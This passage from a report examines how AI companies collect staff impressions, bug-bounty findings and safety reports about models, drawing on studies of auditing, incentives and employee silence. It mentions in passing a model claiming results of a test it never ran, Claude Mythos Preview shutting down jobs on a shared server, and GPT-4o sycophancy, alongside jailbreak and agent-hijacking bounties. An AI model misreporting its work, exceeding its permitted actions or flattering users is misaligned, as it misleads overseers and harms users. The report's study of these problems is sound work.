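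The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no without any follow-up, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 17% of the staff saying yes. Anthropic had not decided in advance what result would count against it. It said only that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all areas of its work, and nobody had said whether five out of 16 (31%) counted as many.

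In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reacted with "Yikes" to the decision to go ahead on the basis of a staff survey, although he thought every other company's system was worse. Anthropic called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it did not rely on the survey alone. It also wrote a report on sabotage risk, partly to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. But METR pointed out that the report still used the survey as its main evidence of the limits of what the model could do by itself.

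METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this view largely on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model taking over a risky field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey provided little evidence for it.

Testers' impressions are generally better evidence that a model has a flaw than that it has none. A tester who says the model seems "off" has reacted to something in its behaviour, but one who says it seems "fine" may have looked in the wrong place. In the illustrative example, a complaint from the testers raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 24%, while no complaint lowers it only to about 2%. The staff in Anthropic's survey had an even harder task because they had to predict what the model could do with tools that did not exist yet.

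### What people without special training find

Research on ordinary users gives some idea of what rank-and-file employees might contribute. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) defines its title phrase as people detecting and investigating harmful behaviour in a system through their normal use of it, and collects 15 cases. In the best known, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones, although Twitter had tested the tool for bias before using it. Users posted their own test images, checked one another's findings and argued about the explanation, though many knew little about how such algorithms work.

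In another case, a user noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English congratulations when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Shen and colleagues also cite a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. Such mistakes are obvious to the people they affect, but a team that includes none of those people can easily miss them.

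These cases show what users can find, but not how often they find it. The researchers started from prominent examples they already knew and searched the news and social media for more. That search could not have found harmful behaviour that a product's millions of users never noticed.

Employees share some of the blind spots of the team that built the product. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI systems. Ten had also tested within their own product teams, which participants said often left problems undiscovered. One complained that much of the company's work on bias involved only its own employees, whose perspectives were extremely limited. Asking lawyers and accountants to take part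 adds people who do other kinds of work, but it doesn't help much if the model fails in a language that no employee speaks.

Companies are more willing to ask employees than outsiders because employees are less likely to publicise what they find. Some of the practitioners feared such publicity from outsiders, and one described users who had looked for the worst possible output and turned it into a story for social media. Another said user reports would be extremely useful if they came only to the company.

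The same interviews help explain why OpenAI went with its numbers. All 12 participants said they needed clear, quantifiable results to persuade their leaders and colleagues. One had only a complicated account of what users disliked, without a percentage, and a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". The participants also warned against settling disagreements by majority vote. In ordinary data labelling, a company removes the person who contradicts everyone else, but in a search for hidden problems that person may be the only one who can see the problem.

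Instructions help testers but also narrow what they look for. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 members of the public test an image generator for harmful bias. All of them struggled to explain which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed something was wrong. One noticed that every picture of "poor people" showed the same style of dress but could not say why this was a problem. OpenAI's expert testers had much the same difficulty, so a lack of training doesn't fully explain it.

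The researchers then built a testing tool, and 45 university students used it on the same image generator. The tool showed the results of two prompts side by side, gave examples of known problems, and asked structured questions when a student wrote a report. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which involved a comparison. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The student, who came from Pakistan, wrote in the report that the difference was unfair to people from there.

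Students who looked at more of the examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). This does not prove that the examples helped, because keener students may have done more of both. Students who read many examples also often submitted close variations on them. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags that students used to mark the affected group, even though the tool pointed out topics that others had neglected. The study had no comparison group without the tool. The researchers had also told everyone to look for bias, which an employee reviewing a contract is not doing.

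Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people try to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from other AI agents. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But the agents' suggestions also influenced what participants tried next, and sometimes narrowed it. Participants frequently accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change. A company that lets a model write up its employees' complaints could therefore receive many well-written reports that contain little of what the employees themselves noticed.

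People also judge models by different standards. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. The volunteers were recruited on social media and nearly all used AI daily, so the general public might answer differently. The researchers also rewrote coding problems to suit several imaginary users and had AI judges choose the better answer from each user's point of view. When the judges took a beginner's point of view, one model's win rate against another rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the rewritten ones. Neutral rewording barely changed the win rate. If real users differ even half as much, two employees can disagree about a model and both be right about their own work.

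### Turning an impression into evidence

A company first needs the saved conversation. The record should include the model version, its standing instructions and any stored memories about the user, because OpenAI found that such memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse. A colleague who types the same question into a fresh session may get a sensible answer and wrongly conclude that the first employee imagined the problem.

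The employee should also write down what they saw before trying to explain it. In the *WeAudit* study, Deng and colleagues asked students what they had observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. Answers to the last question often made it clearer what had bothered the student, even though nobody expected to adopt the suggested fixes. Asked the same question, a tester who could only say that GPT-4o felt off might have said that a better answer would have disagreed with the user.

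Someone then has to try to reproduce the behaviour, and a few attempts are rarely enough. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 20, five attempts have a 77% chance of showing nothing, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. When the complaint is about tone, no single answer may look wrong, so it is better to run a set of ordinary conversations through both the old and the new model and ask people to compare them without knowing which is which. Reproducible records also let a team repeat a successful attack after a fix to see whether the fix worked, which is why the practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted them.

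A second opinion is most useful when the person gives it before hearing the first, since employees tend to agree with colleagues or keep unwelcome views to themselves. In the illustrative example, the chance of a flaw rises from 22% to 63% when a second tester independently says "off", but stays at 22% if the second tester is only repeating the first.

The second readers must also be able to recognise the problem. Deng and colleagues had 84 crowd workers check the students' reports, and on average 80% of them said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. In a few cases most of the crowd workers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspected that these reports came from students whose backgrounds were rare among the crowd workers. A company should therefore record that second readers disagreed and find out why, rather than dismiss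 a report because most of them voted against it.

Finally, before it sees the results, the company has to decide how many objections will delay a release. Suppose again that three testers judge independently, each saying "off" about 60% of flawed updates and 10% of sound ones. If one objection is enough, the company will hold back 94% of flawed updates, but also 27% of sound ones. If it takes two, the figures are 65% and 3%. Testers with the same training will tend to miss the same things, so real results would probably be worse. A one-objection rule makes sense when a delay means two days of extra comparisons, and a two-objection rule when it means cancelling a launch.

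OpenAI has promised to block releases on qualitative signals, but has not said how many testers must object or how strongly. Without such a rule, managers who want to launch can always decide that the testers' unease is too vague to count. Surveys like Anthropic's have the same problem. A company that plans to question respondents further should say so beforehand, and should also question some of those who gave the reassuring answer.

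## Do cash rewards for employees produce useful findings?

Writing a good report about a model takes time away from an employee's other work, and an internal bug bounty pays for that time. The best evidence on these payments comes from a company that rewarded suggestions for improvement rather than safety findings. Its rewards led to better suggestions but not to more of them. Companies that have run bounties for their own staff call them successes but give few numbers, and no AI company appears to have published an account of one.

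### How an internal bounty works

A company first decides who may take part. Dynatrace, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, relied on its research and development staff, who already knew the code. Pluralsight, an online training company, opened its scheme to all employees who receive benefits, including those in sales, legal and facilities.

The company then decides which findings qualify. Dynatrace wanted security flaws in its products, while Pluralsight accepted any security problem, such as people following a colleague through a door without using a badge. Hammond (2022), in *Considerations for running an internal bug bounty program*, warns that an unclear scope brings in reports that are irrelevant or describe known flaws. The article draws on experience of setting up an internal bounty for a former employer.

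A report of an unfixed flaw can show readers how to exploit it, so few people should have access to the report. Dynatrace set up a secret address for submissions. Pluralsight names each finder on an internal "Wall of Fame" but blacks out much of the description of the flaw.

The next step is triage. *Improving Enterprise IT Security by Integrating Crowdsourced Offensive Security* (Kurtishaj, 2021), a master's thesis at TU Wien, lists four checks: whether the report is in scope, whether someone has already reported the flaw, whether it is a real security problem, and whether the company can reproduce it. Security engineers should do all four, since a novice may dismiss a real flaw.

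Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Kurtishaj would also pay someone who notices that a fixed flaw has returned, or who finds a way around the fix, because the company would not otherwise have known. Hammond points out that duplicate reports can be hard to spot, as two people may describe the same flaw quite differently.

Severity usually determines the payment. Dynatrace used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10, and multiplied each score by $25, $50, $75 or $100, depending on the severity band. The reward therefore more than doubled between a score of 3.9 ($97.50) and a score of 4.0 ($200).

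At the company Kurtishaj studied, a panel set each report's score. Its members were the security lead, the head of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and the bounty's coordinator. The engineer who had checked the report also had to attend.

Many public bounties exclude the company's own staff. Employees can see source code and lists of known bugs that outsiders cannot, and the company already pays some of them to find and fix flaws. They could also write bad code, report it, fix it and collect a reward, which Pluralsight wrote its rules partly to prevent.

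A separate staff scheme doesn't entirely solve this problem if outsiders can earn far more. Dynatrace paid its employees at most $1,000 for a flaw. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an outsider can now earn $172,000 from OpenAI for an exceptional critical finding. A gap that large might tempt an employee to pass a finding to a friend outside the company.

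### What companies say about their own schemes

Dynatrace's staff found nearly twice as many flaws as the company had expected. The rewards used up the budget, and Dynatrace doubled it. The company also wrote automated tests to catch the same flaws if they returned. It does not disclose how many people took part or how many flaws it expected, so "nearly twice" could mean 20 flaws or 200. Dynatrace's main complaint was the time it took to check reports and set rewards.

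Pluralsight gave out collectible metal coins that cost about $5 each and had puzzles on them. The first report, three days after the launch, was about an unnecessary backup of sensitive data. Employees later reported access rights that people had kept after changing jobs, and an office door that didn't quite close. Anyone in the building could notice a faulty door, so that report resembles the kind of informal testing an accountant could do on an AI model.

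Pluralsight has awarded more than 100 coins, and three people have earned the top coin by collecting the other four and solving their puzzles. The total may include coins that the company gave to board members and executives who hadn't earned them. The total also doesn't show how many different employees earned a coin.

Hammond gives no counts and recommends a paid bounty platform for almost any internal scheme. The article appears on the website of Intigriti, which sells such a platform.

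Kurtishaj's case shows that a bounty can fail, although this one was for the public rather than employees. An Austrian IT company ran the bounty itself, inviting outsiders to attack its health-records product. It hoped for more than 100 reports, at least 30% of them useful, and an average reward of €500, but received no valid reports. The product may have been very secure, but the company had also done nothing to publicise the bounty, so perhaps hardly anyone looked.

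None of these schemes had a control group, so Dynatrace and Pluralsight cannot show how many of the problems their employees would have reported if asked but not paid.

### The experiment at HCL

*A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas* (Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth, 2017) reports an experiment at HCL Technologies, an Indian outsourcing company whose employees could suggest improvements through an internal website. HCL chose 19 teams that already used the site regularly and randomly assigned some to receive rewards and the rest to a control group. The rewarded teams had about 6,000 employees and the control teams about 5,400.

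For 13 months from June 2010, employees in the rewarded teams earned points towards consumer goods when a client accepted their idea. These points were worth about 2.2% of a junior employee's monthly take-home pay. If the client gave the idea the top rating after HCL had put it into practice, the employee earned points worth about another 40% of that pay. Employees earned nothing for only submitting an idea. The managers who reviewed the ideas, the clients and the unrewarded teams did not know about the experiment.

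The two groups differed somewhat from the start, so the researchers compared how much each had changed from the previous 13 months. They found that rewards raised the chance that HCL would accept an idea for implementation by 15 to 18 percentage points, and the chance that it would share the idea with a client by 19 to 21 points. The ideas' estimated profit also rose by about 36%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

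Rewards had no overall effect on the number of ideas, because more people took part but each submitted fewer. The size of the increase in participation is uncertain. More than 90% of employees submitted nothing, and they may have been unwilling or may not have had an idea. Gibbs and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these two explanations, and estimated that the share of employees willing to contribute rose by almost 18 percentage points. When they separately analysed people who had submitted ideas before the experiment, the model showed no clear change for that group and a rise of only 6.5 points for everyone else.

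When the rewards stopped, participation stayed higher for at least another 13 months, but the quality of the ideas fell back to its earlier level. People seem to have kept submitting ideas out of habit, but no longer had a reason to polish them.

HCL at first concluded that the rewards had failed, and dropped them. It had compared simple averages without allowing for differences between the teams, and had counted ideas still under review. After seeing the researchers' analysis, it introduced similar rewards across the company and added points for submitting an idea. HCL misread its result even though it had randomised its teams, so Dynatrace and Pluralsight could easily be wrong about their own results.

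An idea for improvement resembles a safety finding in that both are extra work for someone with another job, both need a clear written explanation, and most employees never submit either. HCL's reviewers usually didn't know the person whose idea they were judging, which would be a good rule for reviewing findings too.

But HCL's managers and clients had reason to welcome a good idea, whereas a good safety finding can delay a launch that the reviewer wants. Employees can also take time to improve an idea, but a safety finding loses much of its value if it arrives after release. A company may prefer ten rough reports of the same odd behaviour to a single polished one, because the ten show that the behaviour is common. HCL's result therefore supports paying for well-documented findings, but it gives no reason to expect that payment will bring in more observations from employees.

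The rewards were also large relative to the recipients' take-home pay. For someone who takes home $10,000 a month, the equivalent would be $220 for an accepted idea and another $4,000 for a top rating.

### What a reward is worth to the employee

Suppose that a company pays $500 for an accepted finding, and that an employee who searches for five hours has a 30% chance of producing one. The search is then worth:

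$500 × 0.30 ÷ 5 hours = $30 an hour

Engineers at leading AI companies earn several times that, so the money gives them little reason to spend an evening searching. The 30% chance of earning a reward may also be too high. Octopus Deploy's *Bounty program* describes a private bounty in which outside researchers sent the software company more than 200 reports, of which 27 qualified for a reward. At that rate, about 13%, the five-hour search would be worth $13 an hour.

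The calculation is very different for an employee who has already run into a problem during ordinary work. Writing it up might take half an hour, so at a 30% chance of acceptance, the same $500 has an expected value of $300 an hour. The table shows both calculations for Dynatrace's payments.

| Severity | Dynatrace's reward | Value per hour, five-hour search | Value per hour, half-hour write-up |
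|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2.50–$97.50 | $0.15–$5.85 | $1.50–$58.50 |
| Medium | $200–$345 | $12–$21 | $120–$207 |
| High | $525–$667.50 | $32–$40 | $315–$401 |
| Critical | $900–$1,000 | $54–$60 | $540–$600 |

A modest bounty gives employees a fairly strong reason to report a problem but only a weak reason to go looking for one, so it suits informal testing.

If a company also wants its staff to search, protected time will probably motivate them more than a larger prize. An employee whose manager lets other work wait for five hours earns a salary for the search and doesn't have to gamble on a 30% chance of a prize. Recognition also costs little. Pluralsight's coins had almost no cash value, yet people displayed them on their desks and complained about a limit on how many they could earn. In some other fields, the reward for reporting is immunity from punishment.

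### How rewards can distort reporting

Employees might plant faults to collect rewards, and this is harder to rule out with AI models than with ordinary code. An employee who writes training data could plant a fault, and anyone could coax a model into misbehaving and present the result as spontaneous. The company can refuse to pay people for faults in their own work, and it can read the whole session to see what led to the behaviour.

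An employee might also delay reporting a finding until the next bounty opens. Pluralsight awards each person at most one coin per quarter, but it promises an IOU to anyone who reports sooner, which removes the reason to wait. Paying only the first reporter also discourages waiting. If there is a 10% chance each week that a colleague will report the same problem, someone who waits four weeks has a 34% chance of losing the reward. That risk won't deter someone who is sure nobody else has seen the problem, but the date of the session will show how long they waited.

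Dynatrace welcomed competition among its staff, and Hammond recommends leaderboards. Both could draw people away from their own jobs. Gibbs and colleagues report no measure of whether HCL's employees neglected their ordinary work, so how much this happens is unknown. A company could limit it by running the bounty only for the first two weeks of a new model's internal use and capping the hours spent on testing at a number managers have agreed to.

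Paying for every report would encourage people to send in whatever is easiest to find. HCL avoided this during the experiment by paying only for accepted ideas, and Dynatrace by paying as little as $2.50 for a trivial flaw. But employees may then keep quiet about a vague impression that would never earn a reward. So the company still needs its unpaid feedback buttons and chat channels, and should tell staff that a report made there counts as the first report if the problem later earns a reward.

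Some resentment is likely whatever the rules are. Dynatrace found that employees with a strong security background could describe the worst consequences of a flaw better than their colleagues, which could earn them more for the same discovery. The people doing triage can correct for this by working out the consequences themselves, so that reporters only have to describe what happened. Excluding people from the rewards also causes trouble. HCL said little about its experiment inside the company, partly because it feared that other teams would ask for the same reward. An AI company that pays its engineers but not the contractors who use the same model will probably hear less from the contractors.

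The last worry is crowding out, in which payment weakens people's willingness to do something for its own sake. An employee who used to report problems out of duty may feel that a $50 reward turns this into badly paid work. Gibbs and colleagues examined people who had submitted ideas before there was any reward, and found no sign that they contributed less or that their ideas got worse once it was introduced. That is reassuring, but HCL's staff had always had career reasons to submit ideas, so they may not have been acting from duty before the reward. Whatever the company pays, it should keep thanking and answering people whose reports earn nothing.

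### Paying for findings about a model

AI companies' published bounties are for outsiders, but a staff scheme could borrow from them. An early example is Twitter's 2021 bias bounty, which offered prizes for demonstrating harm in the image-cropping tool that users had already criticised.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March. It covers, among other things, AI agents that take harmful actions and attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone else's agent. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, although OpenAI runs private bounties for some of them. The safety and security bounty teams both triage reports and can pass them to each other, so reporters don't need to know whether they have found a safety problem or a security problem. This would help employees without technical training, such as accountants.

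SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with a clear proposed fix. But *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites only six rewarded reports and a three-month average payment of $250, the minimum. The critique's likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people knew about the bounty, or that OpenAI was interpreting its terms narrowly to save money.

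Software flaws can usually be reproduced every time, but a model's output varies from one run to the next. OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to succeed at least 50% of the time to qualify for a reward. One objection, from the forum critique, is that a rarer failure can still do great harm, and this objection is even stronger for employees' findings. Claude Mythos Preview did real damage when it shut down jobs across a shared server, but the employee who saw it probably could not have reproduced it in half of all attempts.

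A 50% rule is also hard to apply fairly with only a few runs. In ten runs, a failure that occurs 30% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing at least five times and qualifying, while one that occurs 60% of the time has a 17% chance of not qualifying. An AI company can avoid much of this problem when its own staff report failures, because it has the record of the original session and can rerun the task hundreds of times. It could accept a single documented case, then base the payment on how often the failure recurs and how much harm it does.

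People often disagree about how much harm a finding could cause. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed a draft scale for those that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the risk, but they may not lower it. A staff scheme could adopt the rule against lowering levels to reassure employees that nobody will mark down an inconvenient finding.

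Anthropic's examples show how much a score can depend on timing. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same behaviour would score zero because every scanner detects it. The scale also cannot rate most of what employees notice, such as a model reporting the results of a test that it never ran.

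The third difficulty is that one underlying fault can produce thousands of bad outputs. A company that paid for each one would soon run out of money, and would learn little after the first few. Jailbreak bounties deal with this by paying most for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works everywhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Anthropic has made similar offers before release, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet deployed.

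Nearly everyone who competes for prizes of this kind wins nothing. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in one such contest and held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. Specialists may accept those odds for the challenge or the prestige, but a lawyer who has noticed something strange in a contract review will not.

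Employees also cannot be expected to know the underlying cause. Finding it may take engineers weeks, and Hammond warns that staff lose interest in a bounty programme when replies and payments are slow. To avoid this, the company could adapt HCL's two-part reward, paying a small fixed sum as soon as triage confirms that the behaviour happened and a larger one when engineers have traced the cause. It could divide the second payment among everyone whose reports helped find the cause, so that the tenth person to notice the same fault still has a reason to report it.

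## Why do employees stay silent about problems they have seen?

A bounty does little for an employee who expects the harm from reporting to outweigh the reward. People often keep problems they notice at work to themselves, and researchers have studied why in restaurants, hospitals, offices and factories. None of the studies described here took place at an AI company, so they show what tends to keep people quiet, but not how strongly each cause affects someone who has seen a model do something odd.

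### What researchers measure

Voice means telling someone higher up about a problem or an idea, informally and by choice, in the hope of improving things. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of 158 papers, uses this narrow definition, which excludes whistleblowing to outsiders and talk that reaches only colleagues. By this definition, a Slack post about an AI model counts as voice only if the employee means it for someone who can act on it.

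Silence means knowingly withholding information about a problem. An accountant who notices that a model invented a figure and says nothing is silent in this sense, but one who overlooks the figure is not. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure speaking up and silence. A manager can rate how often an employee speaks up but can hardly rate what that employee has withheld, so studies of silence depend on what employees are willing to admit.

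In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) developed a survey to measure psychological safety. It asks people how far they agree with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and whether the team tends to hold mistakes against them. Edmondson averaged the answers within each team because psychological safety is a belief that the members share. She distinguished it from closeness, since members of a close team may be reluctant to disagree with one another.

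### Fear and futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs, all students on part-time management courses at one university. Thirty-four (85%) had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up at work. Of those who could speak about some issues but not others, most felt free to discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems in the organisation. Such an employee might report one bad answer from a model but stay silent about doubts that the model was ready for release.

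Interviewees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). One man at a non-profit said that he and his colleagues generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process. This is probably the closest example in the interviews to an employee keeping quiet about a faulty model.

The researchers sorted what people were afraid of, or expected to happen, into five groups.

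| What the employee expected from speaking up | Interviewees, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Damage to a relationship they relied on | 11 |
| No effect | 10 |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 8 |

Adjacent rows in the table differ by only one person, so their order means little. But the table shows that punishment is only one of several fears. A company that promised never to dismiss anyone for reporting a problem, and kept that promise, could still fail to reassure people who worry about their reputation or think nobody will act.

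Milliken and colleagues also offered what they called a speculative explanation of why people are so afraid of being labeled. Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they interpret even an innocent question as an attempt to cause trouble. They trust the person less and leave them out of discussions. The person then finds it harder to get information and help, does the job less well, and loses more credibility. This can happen without anyone deciding to punish the employee, which would make it hard to prove.

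Fear may distort the employee's judgement too. The researchers compared deciding whether to speak up to informally weighing pros and cons, but pointed to experiments in which frightened people remembered more frightening things and overestimated the danger. An employee may, for example, remember one colleague being humiliated for reporting a problem and forget ten reports that managers received politely.

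Employees also learn from one another to stay silent. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One woman decided not to try after hearing that a colleague who took a complaint to the boss was told to expect nothing more. Morrison and Milliken argued in 2000 that employees develop shared beliefs about the danger or pointlessness of speaking up by watching and talking to each other. In *Sounds of Silence*, they compare the result to a company where the chief executive has no clothes on, and everybody discusses it behind closed doors but only the foolish mention it in public.

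The interviews show that many people have stayed silent about a problem at least once, but not what share of problems go unreported. A single example of silence was enough to count toward the 85%. The interviewers also asked for such examples, and the volunteers knew that the study was about speaking to superiors.

### Unspoken rules

Some employees keep quiet without feeling much fear, because speaking up seems improper. Detert and Edmondson examined such beliefs in the four studies of *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), starting with interviews at a large corporation and then using surveys to see how common the beliefs were. People take these beliefs for granted and apply them even to suggestions that would help the organisation. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a summary for communications staff, quotes the researchers' observation that speaking up can seem risky "because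 it seems wrong or out of place".

The researchers tested five beliefs that employees hold, listed in a 2012 summary on the blog From the pages: that the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticise, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they should not go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will have bad consequences. Together these beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other factors explained.

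The belief that employees need solid data before they speak up would stop many of the reports that informal testing depends on, since an employee often has only one strange conversation and no idea what caused it. AI practitioners told Deng, Shen and colleagues that their leaders wanted numbers, so the belief may also be accurate. The belief that employees shouldn't embarrass their boss in public causes a different problem for companies that collect findings in open Slack channels. If the boss is responsible for the faulty feature, a public post looks like an attack. A private message to someone more senior avoids the embarrassment but bypasses the boss.

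Employees may follow these rules without testing them, so a team can stay silent even if its manager has never punished anyone. Explicitly contradicting the rules would probably help. For example, a manager could tell staff that a report needs no explanation or proposed fix, and that the people who built a feature want to see complaints about it in the open channel.

### How managers respond

Managers can make silence more or less likely. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. They compared managers' openness to what employees have to say with transformational leadership, which means inspiring people to work towards change. Openness was more consistently related to employees' suggestions for improvement, even after they allowed for many differences between employees. But employees who speak up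 may also make their managers more open, and this kind of study cannot fully separate the two effects.

Leaders above an employee's direct supervisor also affect whether the employee thinks it is safe or worthwhile to speak up. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010) examined the influence of these "skip-level" leaders through 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational. At an AI company, staff who have watched an executive dismiss a warning before an earlier launch might stay silent even if their team leader is friendly.

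Employees have some reason to expect a penalty for speaking up. The Institute for PR, a public relations research body, summarises three studies that Burris published in 2012. They distinguish challenging voice, which tries to change an accepted practice, from supportive voice, which defends it. In the first study, Burris surveyed 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, and found that managers who challenged existing practices were more likely to receive poor performance ratings. This alone doesn't show that the challenges caused the poor ratings, because people who are doing badly may also complain more.

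In the second study, an experiment, 45 business students and professionals played managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates made supply decisions for an imaginary chain of bookshops, and those who challenged the leader again received lower ratings and less support. The experiments were small and the employees were imaginary or temporary, but the findings make it less likely that the restaurant result arose only because the challengers there were poor performers.

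An employee who reports that an AI model misreads dates in spreadsheets is helping the team finish what it is already doing. But if the employee reports that the model hides its mistakes and says the launch should be delayed, a manager is more likely to resent it, because the team would have to change its plans. Since the penalty for speaking up seems to depend on the request as well as the facts, a company could ask staff only to describe what happened and let somebody else decide what it means for the launch.

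A good relationship with the boss does not reliably lead employees to speak up. MacMillan and colleagues (2019) studied 55 leaders and 214 of their employees, expecting that employees who felt close to their leader would raise more problems and that the leader would listen to them more readily. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that neither was true. Employees with a good relationship may have more to lose from spoiling it, as some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed said they did.

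Feeling powerless also contributes to silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of people in many industries, that linked the two. Lawyers and accountants at an AI company may be more affected than its engineers, because they are likely to feel like beginners when they talk about models, even if they have standing in their own fields.

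### When everyone already knows

Employees also keep quiet because they assume that someone else has reported the problem or soon will. In *The voice bystander effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu and colleagues argued that when many people know about a problem, each feels less responsible for raising it. They expected this especially where colleagues get on well with managers, because those colleagues could easily report the problem.

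Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) reports that people were less willing to speak up about a problem when they thought others knew about it too. This was true in all three studies: a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The result held when the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. So employees who feel safe and expect to be heard may still keep quiet about a fault if they think their colleagues know about it.

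The studies measured each person's willingness, which isn't the same as the chance that the company hears anything. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone witness reports a problem half the time. With eight witnesses who decide independently, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − chance that each person reports)^8

If each of the eight witnesses reports 15% of the time, the company has a 73% chance of hearing about the problem, which is better than with one witness. If each reports only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 34%. The chance is the same as with one witness when each of the eight reports about 8% of the time. Widespread knowledge therefore leads to silence only when it makes people far less willing to report, or when they don't decide independently because they have told each other that somebody must have dealt with it.

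When a company collects findings in a Slack channel, employees who see a post about a similar problem may decide they have nothing to add. Whoever is doing triage could prevent this by replying with the number of cases so far and asking for more. Making one person in each team responsible for passing findings on would also help, though only if that person does it.

### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

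If employees hide problems, the teams with the fewest reports may be the worst ones. The best-known evidence for this is Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had more recorded errors.

Edmondson's paper opens with a patient who was given lidocaine instead of heparin after heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed the wrong bag more than a day after the patient arrived. By then, at least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care. Edmondson argued that failing to notice an error matters as much as making it, and wanted to know whether some groups were better at catching errors before they did harm.

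She studied eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand days of patient care, depending on the unit. Of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists who received a survey about their unit, 159 answered. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey results nor the error counts, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes.

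Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Good relationships and members' ratings of their unit's performance had almost the same correlation with error rates. The pattern became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it.

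Edmondson concluded that the recorded rate depended both on how many errors people made and on how willing they were to report them. Several results support this. The independent researcher's ranking of openness closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Drug harm not caused by human error, which staff had no reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from staff reports, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, which could have been due to chance.

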